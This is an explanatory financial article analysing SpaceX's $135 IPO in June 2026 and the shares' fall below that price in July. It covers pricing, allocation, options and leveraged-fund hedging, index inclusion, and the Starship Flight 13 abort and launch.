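# SpaceX's Fall Below Its $135 IPO Price in July 2026

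## What did SpaceX sell in June 2026, and what does the $135 price mean?

SpaceX, formally Space Exploration Technologies Corp., is an American company that launches rockets and sells satellite internet service under the name Starlink. Since February 2026 it has also developed artificial intelligence. Elon Musk founded the company in 2002 and runs it. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on Friday 12 June 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. At $135 a share, the IPO raised about $75 billion, more than any before it. On Wednesday 15 July the shares traded below $135 for the first time.

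The $135 is the offer price, which investors pay when the banks running an IPO allot them shares. Most people who bought SpaceX stock in its first weeks of trading paid a different price, usually a much higher one.

### Three businesses, one of them profitable

On 3 June, SpaceX filed its preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. In it, SpaceX reports its results in three segments.

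The Space segment flies satellites, cargo and astronauts on the partly reusable Falcon rockets, which since 2023 have carried more than 80% of the mass the world puts into orbit each year. It is also developing Starship, a far larger rocket meant to be fully reusable. By the time of the filing, Starship had made 12 test flights but had not delivered a payload to orbit. Without the $3.0 billion SpaceX spent on Starship research in 2025, the segment would have made an operating profit of about $2.3 billion that year instead of a loss.

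Connectivity is mostly Starlink, which had about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. Its revenue grew by half in 2025. The number of subscribers roughly doubled that year, while the average monthly payment per subscriber fell from $91 to $81.

SpaceX gained its AI segment on 2 February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI startup. xAI had bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, a year earlier. The segment makes the Grok family of AI models, runs X and operates very large data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It also rents out computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for it through May 2029, though either side may end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. At the full rate, the contract brings in $15 billion a year, nearly as much as SpaceX's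 total revenue in 2025.

| Segment, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1 billion | –$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Whole company | $18.7 billion | –$2.6 billion | $20.7 billion |

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers, satellites and rockets. Interest and other items below the operating line lowered the 2025 result to a net loss of $4.9 billion, compared with a profit of $0.8 billion in 2024. SpaceX had another net loss of $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026.

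SpaceX's 2025 results include xAI, even though SpaceX did not own it that year. Because Musk controlled both companies, accounting rules required SpaceX to restate its past results as though the two had already been combined. The 2025 loss is therefore the loss of the combined group investors were buying into. At the operating level, the AI segment accounts for all of that loss, as the other two segments together made an operating profit of $3.8 billion.

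### The terms of the sale

SpaceX offered 555,555,555 new Class A shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. Because the shares were new, the money went to the company, which said it would spend it on AI computing, launch facilities and rockets, and more satellites. In some IPOs, founders and early backers instead sell part of their own holdings and keep the money. A later fall in the share price reduced the value of shareholders' holdings but not the amount SpaceX had raised.

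Those holders also had little voting power. Each Class A share carries one vote, while each Class B share carries ten. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, so he held about 82% of the votes after the sale.

The underwriters, the banks that sell an IPO to investors, also received an over-allotment option, which gave them the right to buy up to 83,333,333 more shares from SpaceX at $135 within 30 days. Traders call this a greenshoe, and it can also be used to support the price of a new stock. The banks exercised the whole option at once. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), dated 15 June, put the final count at 638,888,888 shares and the gross proceeds at about $85.7 billion.

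The last figure, $85.7 billion, is slightly mislabeled. The prospectus gives it as the amount SpaceX expected to keep after fees and expenses. The arithmetic supports that reading, since the shares sold multiplied by $135 come to $86.25 billion, which matches the $86.2 billion in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Investors at US Brokers Got at Least One IPO Share* (2026). The difference is small relative to the total, but it explains why two figures are reported for the same sale.

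SpaceX had about 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the sale, so the $135 price implied a market value (share price times shares outstanding) of about $1.78 trillion. The IPO sold just under 5% of those shares to the public, and they made up most of the float, the shares that can be freely traded. Nearly all the rest were under a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing shareholders from selling for a set time after an IPO. SpaceX's lock-up was due to loosen in stages, starting with its first quarterly results as a listed company.

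### How SpaceX arrived at $135

A company going public normally sets its offer price through a roadshow, a series of meetings where it and its bankers present the business to large investors. The bankers publish a price range, collect orders and feedback on the range, and set the final price the night before trading starts. SpaceX looked set to do the same on 1 June, when the cover page of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still had blanks for the bottom and top of a range. Two days later, before the roadshow began, the company replaced the blanks with a single price.

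Matt Kennedy of the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital said that with the price already set, the roadshow was less about finding out what investors would pay and more about selling them the shares, according to Reuters' *Five ways Elon Musk's SpaceX upended Wall Street's IPO playbook* (2026).

SpaceX had privately sounded out investors before the IPO, according to Reuters' *SpaceX sets $135 price for blockbuster IPO, upending Wall Street convention*. The company had indicated a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, but some of the investors wanted $1.5 trillion or less. Based on the number of shares in the prospectus, $1.5 trillion is roughly $115 a share. So at least some large investors had told SpaceX that $135 was too high before the stock began trading.

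IBTimes UK's *SpaceX IPO Retail Allocation*, citing Bloomberg, reports that orders passed $250 billion, more than three times the $75 billion on offer. Orders are a poor measure of real demand here, since investors who expect to receive a fraction of what they request have reason to request more. Still, SpaceX had room to charge more than the $135 it confirmed on 11 June. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* named a maximum price of $162, which the company legally had to give small investors in Europe, and promised one final price for every buyer worldwide.

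SpaceX and its lead banks negotiated the $135 price before any trading had tested it. They considered market conditions, the company's results and prospects, and the valuations of businesses they thought comparable.

### Who got shares at $135

The banks received orders for far more shares than were available, so they had to ration them. Finance professor Jay Ritter estimates in Moneywise's *Retail investors got at least one SpaceX IPO share* (2026) that large institutions get about 95% of the shares in a typical sought-after IPO. Fortune (2026) reported before the sale that SpaceX planned to set aside as much as 30% for individual, or "retail", investors, compared with the usual 5% to 10%. They ultimately received about 20%, or some $17 billion of stock. The company also reserved up to 5% of the offering for employees and people its executives chose, and exempted those shares from the lock-up.

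Every eligible customer who asked for shares through five large US brokers got at least one, Bloomberg found, but many got few. Ross Cameron, who runs a trading-education business, asked for 4,250 shares and received 147, the Star-Telegram reported. Institutions also had trouble getting shares. One professional investor told Reuters that when he tried to buy through Goldman Sachs, he heard that allotments were a "David Solomon level decision", meaning one for the bank's chief executive. His banker suggested that he buy after the listing.

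Buying after the listing means buying from another investor, at whatever price the two sides agree on. When demand for an IPO far exceeds supply, buyers can satisfy the excess only once trading begins, according to the SEC's investor guide *Initial Public Offerings*. Nasdaq gathers the waiting orders and opens a new stock at the price that matches the most of them. SpaceX opened at $150 on 12 June, 11% above the offer price. It closed that day at $160.95, 19% above the offer price, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). On 16 June, the shares touched $225.64.

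News coverage sometimes confuses the IPO price with the price of the first trade. In late June, BeInCrypto's *SpaceX Shares Dip Below IPO Price, Valuation Falls Below $2 Trillion* reported that the stock had fallen below "the $150 IPO price", but $150 was the opening trade price. The IPO price was $135, and the shares did not fall to it for about another three weeks.

### Four buyers on 15 July

When they did reach it, they went through it only briefly. The shares fell as far as $132.28 on 15 July and then recovered to close at $135.27, according to Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026). The $132.28 is an intraday low, the lowest price in a trading session, which may differ from the closing price. The first close below $135 came a day later, at $131.11, as Nora Redmond, in *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*, reported for MarketWatch. (Another Reuters story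 that week, by Laura Matthews, in *SpaceX's slide below IPO price risks turning blockbuster IPO into confidence test*, has the 15 July low at $132.15. The 13 cents make no difference to what follows.)

Suppose four people each invested $10,000 in SpaceX, with no fees and fractional shares allowed, and still held their shares at the low of 15 July.

| Bought at | Price | Shares | Worth at $132.28 | Loss |
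|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135.00 | 74.1 | $9,799 | 2% |
| Opening trade, 12 June | $150.00 | 66.7 | $8,819 | 12% |
| First close, 12 June | $160.95 | 62.1 | $8,219 | 18% |
| Peak, 16 June | $225.64 | 44.3 | $5,862 | 41% |

"Below the IPO price" describes the first row, which is the mildest case. Until 15 July, nobody had bought SpaceX on the exchange for less than $135. So at $132.28, everyone who had bought in the IPO or since and still held their shares had lost at least 2%, except people who bought that day as the price fell. The gap between the market price and the offer price is the smallest loss among the earlier public buyers, and it doesn't show how much the typical buyer lost.

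The typical loss is harder to estimate because it depends on how many shares changed hands at each price. Very few people can have bought at exactly $225.64. The two middle rows are more ordinary cases, showing what investors paid if they got no allotment, or only a token one, and bought on the first day instead. The percentages also understate how much the price had to rise for later buyers to break even. From $132.28, the first investor needed a rise of 2% and the fourth needed 71%.

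Some investors had large gains even at the stock's low. Those who received shares at $135 and sold at the first close made 19% in a day, although brokers may restrict customers who sell that quickly from taking part in future IPOs. People who had held SpaceX since before the listing had mostly paid far less than $135. In May 2025, before the merger with xAI, SpaceX valued its employees' shares at $37 each, adjusted for a later stock split. In the spring of 2026, it bought back a small number of Class A shares at an average of about $105. At $132.28, employees' shares from 2025 were still worth more than three times the May 2025 valuation, but in mid-July the lock-up kept most of these employees from selling.

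## Why did the shares climb to $225 and lose the gain within a month?

SpaceX's shares rose for three trading days, from Friday 12 June to Tuesday 16 June, then fell back over the next four weeks. By Monday 13 July they were at about $139, about $4 above the offer price. Investing.com's daily price table, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* (2026), covers the first 14 sessions.

| Session | Low | High | Close | Change | Shares traded |
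|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 12 June | $149.34 | $176.52 | $160.95 | +19.2% | 522 million |
| Mon 15 June | $168.35 | $193.00 | $192.50 | +19.6% | 256 million |
| Tue 16 June | $195.13 | $225.64 | $201.80 | +4.8% | 322 million |
| Wed 17 June | $187.01 | $213.80 | $191.82 | –4.9% | 202 million |
| Thu 18 June | $172.11 | $190.00 | $185.00 | –3.6% | 272 million |
| Mon 22 June | $154.00 | $176.75 | $154.60 | –16.4% | 169 million |
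| Tue 23 June | $147.11 | $165.50 | $156.11 | +1.0% | 156 million |
| Wed 24 June | $150.72 | $159.86 | $154.54 | –1.0% | 76 million |
| Thu 25 June | $150.00 | $160.65 | $153.00 | –1.0% | 62 million |
| Fri 26 June | $148.51 | $158.40 | $153.23 | +0.2% | 127 million |
| Mon 29 June | $151.74 | $166.17 | $164.19 | +7.2% | 81 million |
| Tue 30 June | $161.64 | $172.40 | $170.86 | +4.1% | 82 million |
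| Wed 1 July | $155.00 | $171.74 | $157.54 | –7.8% | 109 million |
| Thu 2 July | $155.88 | $162.16 | $162.00 | +2.8% | 61 million |

(The first change is from the $135 offer price. The market was closed on 19 June.)

The record close was $201.80, on 16 June. StatMuse (2026) has the same figure in a separate list of closes, and Reuters reported it that evening. Equibles' *SPCX · Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) instead gives $211.39 as the highest closing price since the listing. But the shares traded as high as $211.39 in only two sessions, 16 and 17 June, and they closed those at $201.80 and $191.82. The higher figure may be an after-hours price included in a list of closes by mistake, though that is a guess.

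### Three days up

First-day trading came to $85.3 billion, according to *SpaceX ETFs Contribute to 'Flowmageddon'* (Basar, 2026). That is almost exactly what the IPO raised. Many of the traded shares must have changed hands several times, since plenty of people who received stock at $135 kept it.

The shares made their biggest gain of the three days on Monday, although there was little news about the business. Investors in Asia, most of whom had been asleep during the debut, started buying on Sunday night New York time (Axios, *SpaceX leveraged ETFs and options add to the investing frenzy*, 2026). Small investors were also buying heavily. Vanda Research, a firm that tracks them, estimated that their net purchases of SpaceX over two sessions nearly matched their net purchases of all US stocks in the previous week (Singh and Sriram, *SpaceX surges after blockbuster IPO debut*, 2026). Musk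 also wrote on X that SpaceX could reach $1 trillion of annual revenue by 2030, more than 50 times its 2025 figure.

On Tuesday the shares kept rising while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all stocks on the exchange, fell 1.2%, so the gain was specific to SpaceX. Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading told Reuters that the stock "feels like one of those meme stocks", meaning shares that small investors bid up together with little regard for the company's business.

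SpaceX announced that day that it would use its right to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, with $60 billion of new shares. Paying in new shares instead of cash reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company. At Tuesday's closing price, $60 billion was about 297 million shares, or 2.3% of the 13.2 billion outstanding. The analyst Nicolas Owens lowered his estimate of the stock's value from $63 to $62 a share because of the deal, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026).

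The purchase can't explain much of the price in either direction. SpaceX's market value rose by about $122 billion on Tuesday, and at the day's high it was up by about $436 billion. If SpaceX had been given Cursor for nothing, and Cursor was worth every dollar of the $60 billion, that would still cover only half of the gain at the close. A 2.3% dilution is also far too small to account for the 31% that the shares had lost from their peak by 22 June. (The deal closed on 14 August. By then the share price had dropped a good deal, and Equibles puts the purchase at $42.5 billion.)

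### How hedging can push a price up

Traders at the time attributed the climb to new financial products that can force somebody to buy shares because the price has risen. Options on SpaceX began trading on Tuesday morning, and funds that magnify the stock's daily moves had begun trading on Monday.

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a set price, the strike, until a set date. The seller is often a dealer, a firm that profits from the gap between buying and selling prices and doesn't want to bet on SpaceX. If a dealer sells 1,000 calls with a strike of $220 while the shares trade at $200, it may have to deliver 100,000 shares, because each contract covers 100.

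The calls may well expire worthless, so the dealer doesn't need to hold all 100,000 shares. The right number depends on how much the calls gain when the shares rise by a dollar. If they gain 40 cents per share covered, the dealer buys 40,000 shares, and any profit on those cancels the loss on the calls. If the shares then rise to $210, the calls become more likely to pay off and gain 50 cents per dollar instead of 40. The dealer now needs 50,000 shares and has to buy another 10,000 in a market that is already rising. That can lift the price again, which requires more buying. Traders call this loop a gamma squeeze, because gamma is the rate at which the 40-cent figure changes as the share price moves.

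How dealers' hedging affects the share price depends on who sold the calls. If investors sell calls to a dealer, the dealer profits when the shares rise, so it hedges by selling shares and sells more as the price climbs. This hedging makes the stock less volatile.

Leveraged funds are simpler because arithmetic determines their trades. A fund that promises twice the stock's daily move and has $100 million of investors' money needs $200 million of exposure. If the shares rise 10%, the exposure grows to $220 million and the investors' money to $120 million. The fund now needs $240 million of exposure, so it has to add $20 million before the next day. After a 10% fall, it has to cut $20 million. In general, a fund with assets *A* that promises *L* times the daily move must trade *L*(*L* – 1) × *r* × *A* after the stock moves by *r*.

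Funds that bet against a stock also buy after it rises and sell after it falls. With *L* at –2, the formula's multiplier is still positive, but it is 6 instead of 2, so these funds trade three times as much per dollar of assets. The SpaceX funds that launched on Monday included some that bet on the stock and some that bet against it. Many such funds hold swaps, which are contracts with a bank, and the bank usually buys or sells the actual shares to cover itself.

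The daily reset costs investors in these funds money. In an example from Axios' *Boom in ETFs tied to shares of Elon Musk's SpaceX* (2026), $1,000 in a double fund becomes $1,200 after a 10% rise and $960 after a 10% fall the next day, while $1,000 in the shares would end at $990. The losses were larger with SpaceX. Before fees, $1,000 in a double fund at Monday's close would have been worth about $616 a week later, compared with $803 in the shares.

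### Did it happen here?

The start of options trading probably lifted the shares somewhat on Tuesday morning. *SpaceX options debut pulls record demand as investors chase rocket stock* (Ahmed and Matthews, 2026) reported that investors traded about 1.8 million SpaceX option contracts on the first day. The previous record for a debut was about 365,000, set by Facebook in 2012. Brent Kochuba, founder of the options research firm SpotGamma, told Reuters that demand leaned toward calls and had probably helped lift the shares early in the session. *SpaceX vaults past Amazon's market value as options listing fuels surge* (Chauhan, Singh and Ahmed, 2026) called the options launch a big driver of the day's gains.

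The timing of the peak is consistent with a link to option trading. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Options Trading Starts Strong as Traders Chase Musk Mania* (2026), published at 10:48 a.m., reported that more than 600,000 contracts had traded by 10:35 and mentioned a 17% gain in the shares. The day's high of $225.64 was 17.2% above Monday's close, so the shares reached their peak, or came very close to it, within about 80 minutes of the first option trade.

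But options hedging could have produced at most the last $25 of the rise. The shares opened on Tuesday at $200.51, before anyone had traded an option on them, and had already made $65.51 of their $90.64 gain from the offer price to the peak. By the close they had lost nearly all of the last $25, even though options trading continued all afternoon.

There is also evidence that dealers were not positioned for a squeeze, at least by the end of the day. Langer (2026), in *Bagved optionshandlen på Space- X*, a Danish digest of market commentary, reproduces a SpotGamma estimate that dealers had bought more options than they had sold. SpotGamma concluded that a further squeeze would be harder. Calls outnumbered puts, which give the right to sell, by only 1.3 to 1, and several of the largest trades were hedges by people who already owned the stock. In one, an investor bought 27,000 puts with a strike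 of $205 and sold the same number of calls with a strike of $225, both expiring in September, after the first big lock-up release. A dealer on the other side of that trade would have sold SpaceX shares to hedge it.

A squeeze could still have happened on Tuesday morning, since SpotGamma's estimate is a model of dealers' positions afterwards. Only the dealers' own trading desks can see their hedges directly.

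The leveraged funds look too small to have moved the share price much. There were 11 of them, and Basar reports that they traded a little over $1 billion on Monday and more than $3 billion on Tuesday. Nearly all held more than $100 million each. If they held $2 billion between them, all in funds designed to return twice the stock's daily move, they would have had to buy about $190 million of exposure after Tuesday's 4.8% gain. Turnover in SpaceX shares that day was $61 billion. New money coming into the funds mattered more than this daily reset, because the funds had to buy two dollars of stock for every dollar invested, but $4 billion of purchases over two days would still have been a small part of the trading.

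The remaining explanation is that many people wanted the stock, the IPO had given most of them few shares or none, and only a small part of the company could be traded. Some buyers also expected index funds to buy after them.

### The 22 June fall

The shares first fell on Wednesday 17 June, losing 4.9% while the Nasdaq Composite lost 1.3%. On Thursday the index gained 1.9%, but SpaceX fell again, at one point to $172.11, before recovering about two-thirds of the day's loss. According to Semafor, news that SpaceX planned to sell bonds came out that Thursday.

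On Monday 22 June, the shares dropped 16.4% to $154.60. That took about $400 billion off SpaceX's market value, the second-largest one-day dollar loss for any company, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in InvestmentNews' *SpaceX IPO rocket plunges $400B wiping $300B off Musk’s fortune* (2026).

Reporters gave at least five reasons for the fall. The events they cited are well documented, but the link between any of them and the fall is inferred, and most look too small to explain it.

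Technology shares fell that day. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.3%, and Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom lost more than 4% each. If SpaceX had moved three times as much as the index, the market's decline would account for about 4 of the 16 percentage points it lost.

Interest rates also rose slightly. The yield on two-year US government debt went up 0.05 percentage points to 4.23% because investors had begun to expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates as early as September. Higher rates hurt a company like SpaceX more than most because its value depends more on profits far in the future, which are worth less today when safe investments pay more. But raising a discount rate of 8% by 0.05 points lowers today's value of a profit due in 15 years by only about 0.7%.

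The bond sale got the most attention, and Financial News' *SpaceX Plunges for Third Straight Day on Bond Issuance* (2026) named it as the trigger. SpaceX formally launched the sale on Monday, aiming to raise about $20 billion, and ended up raising $25 billion. The company held $100.8 billion in cash and planned to use the proceeds to refinance a $20 billion bridge loan. Some investors may have disliked the company borrowing ten days after the largest IPO in history. But they had known about the planned sale since Thursday, when the shares closed down only 3.6%.

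The other two reasons are even weaker. The index company MSCI reportedly gave SpaceX its lowest rating for environmental, social and governance risks, but this matters mainly to funds that screen their holdings by such ratings. X also had a temporary outage, but the entire segment that contains X brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

The fall on 22 June seems to have been due more to a lack of buyers than to news. Only 169 million shares changed hands, fewer than in any earlier session, whereas a rush of sellers would normally produce heavy volume. It looks as though the previous week's buyers had stopped buying, so each sale moved the price further. Less than a third of the day's loss had occurred when the shares opened at $176.04, by which point the weekend news and the morning's announcements should have had most of their effect. The rest came during the day, and the shares closed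 60 cents above their low. Leveraged funds may have contributed more to this fall than to the earlier rise. With the same assumed $2 billion, they would have had to cut about $660 million of exposure, roughly 2% of the day's turnover, and such funds do most of that near the close.

The price rose by half in three days with hardly any new information about the business, then lost most of that gain over the next three sessions with about as little reason. This judgment rests on circumstantial evidence, but it at least explains the size of the fall, which the five news items together do not.

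### The index funds arrive on schedule

For the rest of June the shares moved between about $147 and $172. Optimists still expected additional demand from index funds. These funds copy a published list of stocks, so they have to buy a company's shares when it joins the list, whatever the price.

The Nasdaq-100 lists 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange. New companies used to wait a long time before they could join. Nasdaq (2026) consulted investors in February about changing the index rules, and the new rules took effect on 1 May, six weeks before SpaceX listed. The Pulse of NH's *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* explains that the change allowed "fast entry" for some very large IPOs. SpaceX joined on Tuesday 7 July, after 15 trading sessions.

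Funds and other products worth more than $800 billion track the index. J.P. Morgan estimated that they would buy $4.3 billion of SpaceX stock, starting after the close on 6 July (Quartz, 2026). At $162 a share, that is about 27 million shares, less than half the number traded on 2 July, the quietest session since the listing.

An earlier test of the effect of such buying came on 26 June, when funds that follow the Russell indexes had to add SpaceX. *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next* (Randewich, 2026) reported that about $19 billion of the shares changed hands, almost half in the final minutes, and the price rose 0.15%.

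Billions of dollars of compulsory buying by index funds can leave a share price unchanged if everyone knows the date in advance. Reuters reported on 16 June that SpaceX was in line for fast entry to the Nasdaq-100, and Nasdaq confirmed the date on 26 June. Traders who expected the funds to buy on 6 July could buy in June and sell to them. If enough traders did so, the price would rise in June, and the funds would find plenty of willing sellers on 6 July. Once the funds had bought, the early buyers would have no reason left to hold the stock. The 11.5% rise over 29 and 30 June would fit this pattern, but MSCI was adding SpaceX to its own indexes at the same time, and the shares lost most of the rise on 1 July, before the Nasdaq-100 funds had bought anything.

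The shares fell 16.5%, from $162.00 on 2 July, the last close before the holiday weekend, to $135.27 on 15 July. The end of the index buying explains why the price had no support, but not why so many holders wanted to sell, because the index funds were not selling. On 13 July the shares were about 7% below the $150 opening trade, according to *SpaceX stock is sinking toward its IPO price* (Tolomia, 2026). After falling again on 14 July, they were within a single day's move of the $135 offer price.

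## When did the shares fall below $135, and what happened in the next two weeks?

SpaceX first traded below $135 on Wednesday 15 July and first closed below it on Thursday 16 July. The shares fell in ten of the 13 sessions from 15 to 31 July and ended the month at $108.37, almost 20% below the offer price. The closing prices are from Fund Library's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*.

| Session | Close | Change | Against $135 | Starship |
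|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 15 July | $135.27 | –0.6% | +0.2% | |
| Thu 16 July | $131.11 | –3.1% | –2.9% | Launch aborted, after the close |
| Fri 17 July | $123.99 | –5.4% | –8.2% | |
| Mon 20 July | $119.85 | –3.3% | –11.2% | New date set: 23 July |
| Tue 21 July | $123.54 | +3.1% | –8.5% | |
| Wed 22 July | $115.26 | –6.7% | –14.6% | |
| Thu 23 July | $118.24 | +2.6% | –12.4% | Launch put off because of cloud |
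| Fri 24 July | $115.07 | –2.7% | –14.8% | Flight 13, after the close |
| Mon 27 July | $113.50 | –1.4% | –15.9% | |
| Tue 28 July | $116.41 | +2.6% | –13.8% | |
| Wed 29 July | $112.55 | –3.3% | –16.6% | |
| Thu 30 July | $112.20 | –0.3% | –16.9% | |
| Fri 31 July | $108.37 | –3.4% | –19.7% | |

### Two dates for one break

A single trade below $135, however small, counts as an intraday break. A close below $135 depends on the day's official closing price, which Nasdaq sets in an auction at 4 p.m. New York time and funds use to value their holdings. The closing price therefore reflects far more buying and selling than an intraday low that may have lasted a few seconds.

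On 15 July, the shares fell below $135 during trading but closed above it. At 2:31 p.m. New York time, The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) carried an early version of the Reuters story with the shares at $134. It warned that "if the decline sticks", investors who had paid the IPO price would have paper losses (losses on shares they still own) for the first time. At closing prices, someone with 100 shares from the IPO had a gain of $27 that day and a loss of $389 the next day.

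Analysts and reporters at the time blamed profit-taking, a stretched valuation, the unwinding of bullish bets, debt-funded AI spending, possible interest-rate rises, the approaching lock-up release and, from 17 July, trouble with Starship. Steve Sosnick of the brokerage Interactive Brokers told Reuters that nothing had happened lately to remind people why they had bought SpaceX. The company was about to attempt its first Starship launch since the IPO, which might have given them a reminder.

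### The launch that stopped at ignition

Much of the optimism about SpaceX depends on Starship, which is still in testing. Redmond reported that analysts at the research firm Bernstein expected the rocket to make 3,543 launches in 2031, or almost ten a day, about 90% of them for orbital data centers.

The previous flight, in May, was the first of a redesigned model called Version 3. The booster, the first stage that lifts the rocket off the ground, failed to complete the burn that should have brought it back for a controlled landing, and it crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. The upper stage lost an engine early, and SpaceX skipped a planned test of restarting an engine in space. On Monday 13 July the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses US launches, closed its investigation of that flight and cleared the next one. Flight 13 would attempt the missed steps and release 20 real Starlink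 satellites of a new, larger type.

The countdown reached ignition at 6:45 p.m. New York time on Thursday 16 July. Four of the booster's 33 engines failed to start, according to Spaceflight Now's *Post-ignition anomaly causes abort of SpaceX’s Starship Flight 13* (2026), and the onboard system shut the rest down, leaving the rocket intact on the pad. Starship can launch with at most two engines out, SpaceX communications manager Dan Huot said during the webcast. Musk first said that SpaceX would replace two engines and probably launch early the next week. Engineers then found irregular behavior in six engines, and the company replaced all six, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Successful Flight for Starship IFT-13* (2026).

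The abort came almost three hours after the stock market closed, so it did not contribute to the first close below $135 earlier that day, though news stories often reported the two events together. On Friday, the first full session in which investors could respond to the abort, the shares fell 5.4% to $123.99, which took about $94 billion off SpaceX's market value.

The eight-day delay alone can't explain much of Friday's fall. Even if all of SpaceX's future profits depended on Starship and the abort pushed every one of them back by eight days, the company would lose less than 0.2% of its value at a discount rate of 8% a year. For the abort to explain the rest of the fall, investors would have had to treat it as evidence about Starship's reliability, and so about whether the later profits would arrive at all. That isn't absurd, given the number of launches in analysts' forecasts. But a safety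 system that stops a launch when engines fail has done its job, and the shares had already been losing about 3% a day that week. The abort may explain the two or three percentage points by which Friday's fall exceeded that rate.

### Did anyone care about $135 itself?

By Friday some commentators, including The Motley Fool in *Why SpaceX Stock Dropped on Friday* (2026), were calling SpaceX a "broken IPO", market slang for a new stock that trades below its offer price. Sosnick thought that a fall of a couple of dollars below $135 was no tragedy in itself, but that it mattered to investors' psychology because SpaceX was so prominent. If he was right, there should be some sign that people traded differently once the price reached that level.

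The underwriters are the most obvious candidates to support the price. In a typical IPO, they sell about 15% more shares than the company initially agrees to issue, so they start out owing shares to investors. If the price rises, they use the over-allotment option to get those shares from the company at the offer price. If it falls, they can buy them more cheaply on the exchange, which helps hold the price near the offer price. SpaceX's banks had taken all their extra shares from the company by 15 June, so a month later they no longer needed to buy shares in the market, and the stock lacked the support that many new stocks have at the offer price.

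Ordinary holders could have sped up the fall or slowed it. Some investors leave stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if the price drops to a chosen level, and the offer price is a natural choice. A cluster of such orders just under $135 would have sped up the fall there. Other investors hate to sell at a loss. If many people with IPO shares felt that way, they would have stopped selling once the price dropped below the $135 they had paid, and the fall would have slowed.

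Neither effect is easy to see. On Wednesday the shares went about 2% below $135 and came back, which is not how a cascade of automatic selling usually looks. The recovery might mean that buyers considered $135 a bargain, but if so, they had lost interest by the next day's close. The broader pace changed little as well:

| Period | Sessions | Average daily fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 July, closing above $135 | 4 | 2.9% |
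| 16 to 20 July, closing below $135 | 3 | 3.9% |
| The same, without 17 July | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares fell slightly faster below the $135 offer price than above it, but most of the difference comes from the session after the Starship abort. Seven days is a very small sample, and selling by one group could have hidden buying by another. Records of the orders waiting at each price would be a much better test of whether the offer price affected trading. Still, the closing prices alone show little sign that $135 was important, and it probably influenced headlines more than the share price.

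### Seven losses, a bounce and a bigger loss

On the morning of Monday 20 July, SpaceX had a new Starship launch date, Thursday 23 July, but the shares fell again that day and closed at $119.85. Briefing.com's *SpaceX losing altitude again* (2026) took this to mean that investors wanted a successful mission and not just another date. That is possible, but Starship may not have been why investors were selling, since the run of daily losses began on 10 July, four trading days before the abort. The loss on 20 July was the seventh in a row, and the shares fell 21% over those seven sessions.

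The shares rose 3.1% on Tuesday. Raghunath (2026), in *SpaceX Stock Rallies After Macquarie Reiterates Outperform Rating Following Recent Dip*, credited the investment bank Macquarie, which had repeated its forecast that the stock would do better than the market. A repeated forecast is a weak explanation for a rally, especially since favorable opinions of SpaceX were already common that week. The lowest price target among the 13 analysts Yahoo counted was $200, though the count evidently left out Morningstar's Nicolas Owens, who had valued the shares at $62 in June. After seven losses in a row, some traders may have thought the stock was due for a rise.

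On Wednesday 22 July the shares fell 6.7% to $115.26, more than erasing the gain and cutting SpaceX's market value by about $109 billion. Barron's found little news to explain the drop, and The Motley Fool's *SpaceX shares continue to slide. What's the next catalyst for a recovery?* (2026) reported no specific cause. SpaceX announced that week that it would publish its results on 4 August, which settled when the lock-up would begin to loosen, but analysts had already expected the results in the first week of August, so they learned little from the announcement. In August the analyst Gil Luria told Fortune (2026) that the whole slide from about $152 on 9 July had been in anticipation of the lock-up release, though this doesn't explain why so much of it came that Wednesday.

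The 6.7% fall may not need a particular explanation. In the 14 sessions from 1 to 21 July, SpaceX's closing price rose or fell by an average of 3.5% a day, about half as much. The shares had already had two larger falls that month, 7.8% on 1 July and 6.8% on 7 July. In a stock this volatile, a drop of that size can be expected roughly every couple of weeks, even on days without much news.

The shares first fell below the $135 IPO price on 15 July, a week before the 22 July fall. They started the 22nd more than $11 under it and closed below it for the fifth trading day in a row. Some later coverage was imprecise about the date of the first drop. Quartz (2026) said on 28 July that the stock had first crossed its IPO price "last week", which would mean between 20 and 24 July.

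SpaceX closed at $115.26 on Wednesday, after less than six weeks of trading. That price valued the company at about $1.52 trillion, close to the $1.5 trillion that some large investors had suggested as an upper limit before the IPO.

### Starship flies and the shares fall

The shares gained 2.6% on Thursday 23 July, the day of the planned launch. SpaceX then postponed the flight because clouds would have blocked the cameras. It wanted clear pictures of the heat shield, since the rocket would take more aerodynamic stress on the way up than on any earlier flight. The shares lost 2.7% before Friday's launch.

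Starship lifted off at 6:51 p.m. New York time on Friday with all 33 booster engines firing. Payload's *Starship Sticks the Water Landing on Flight 13* reports that the upper stage then released 20 Starlink V3 satellites, the first working ones Starship had carried after six flights with dummies. SpaceX contacted all of them by radio and laser, and six used cameras to inspect the ship's heat shield. The flight was suborbital, too slow to stay in space, so the satellites fell back and burned up about 20 minutes after their release, as planned.

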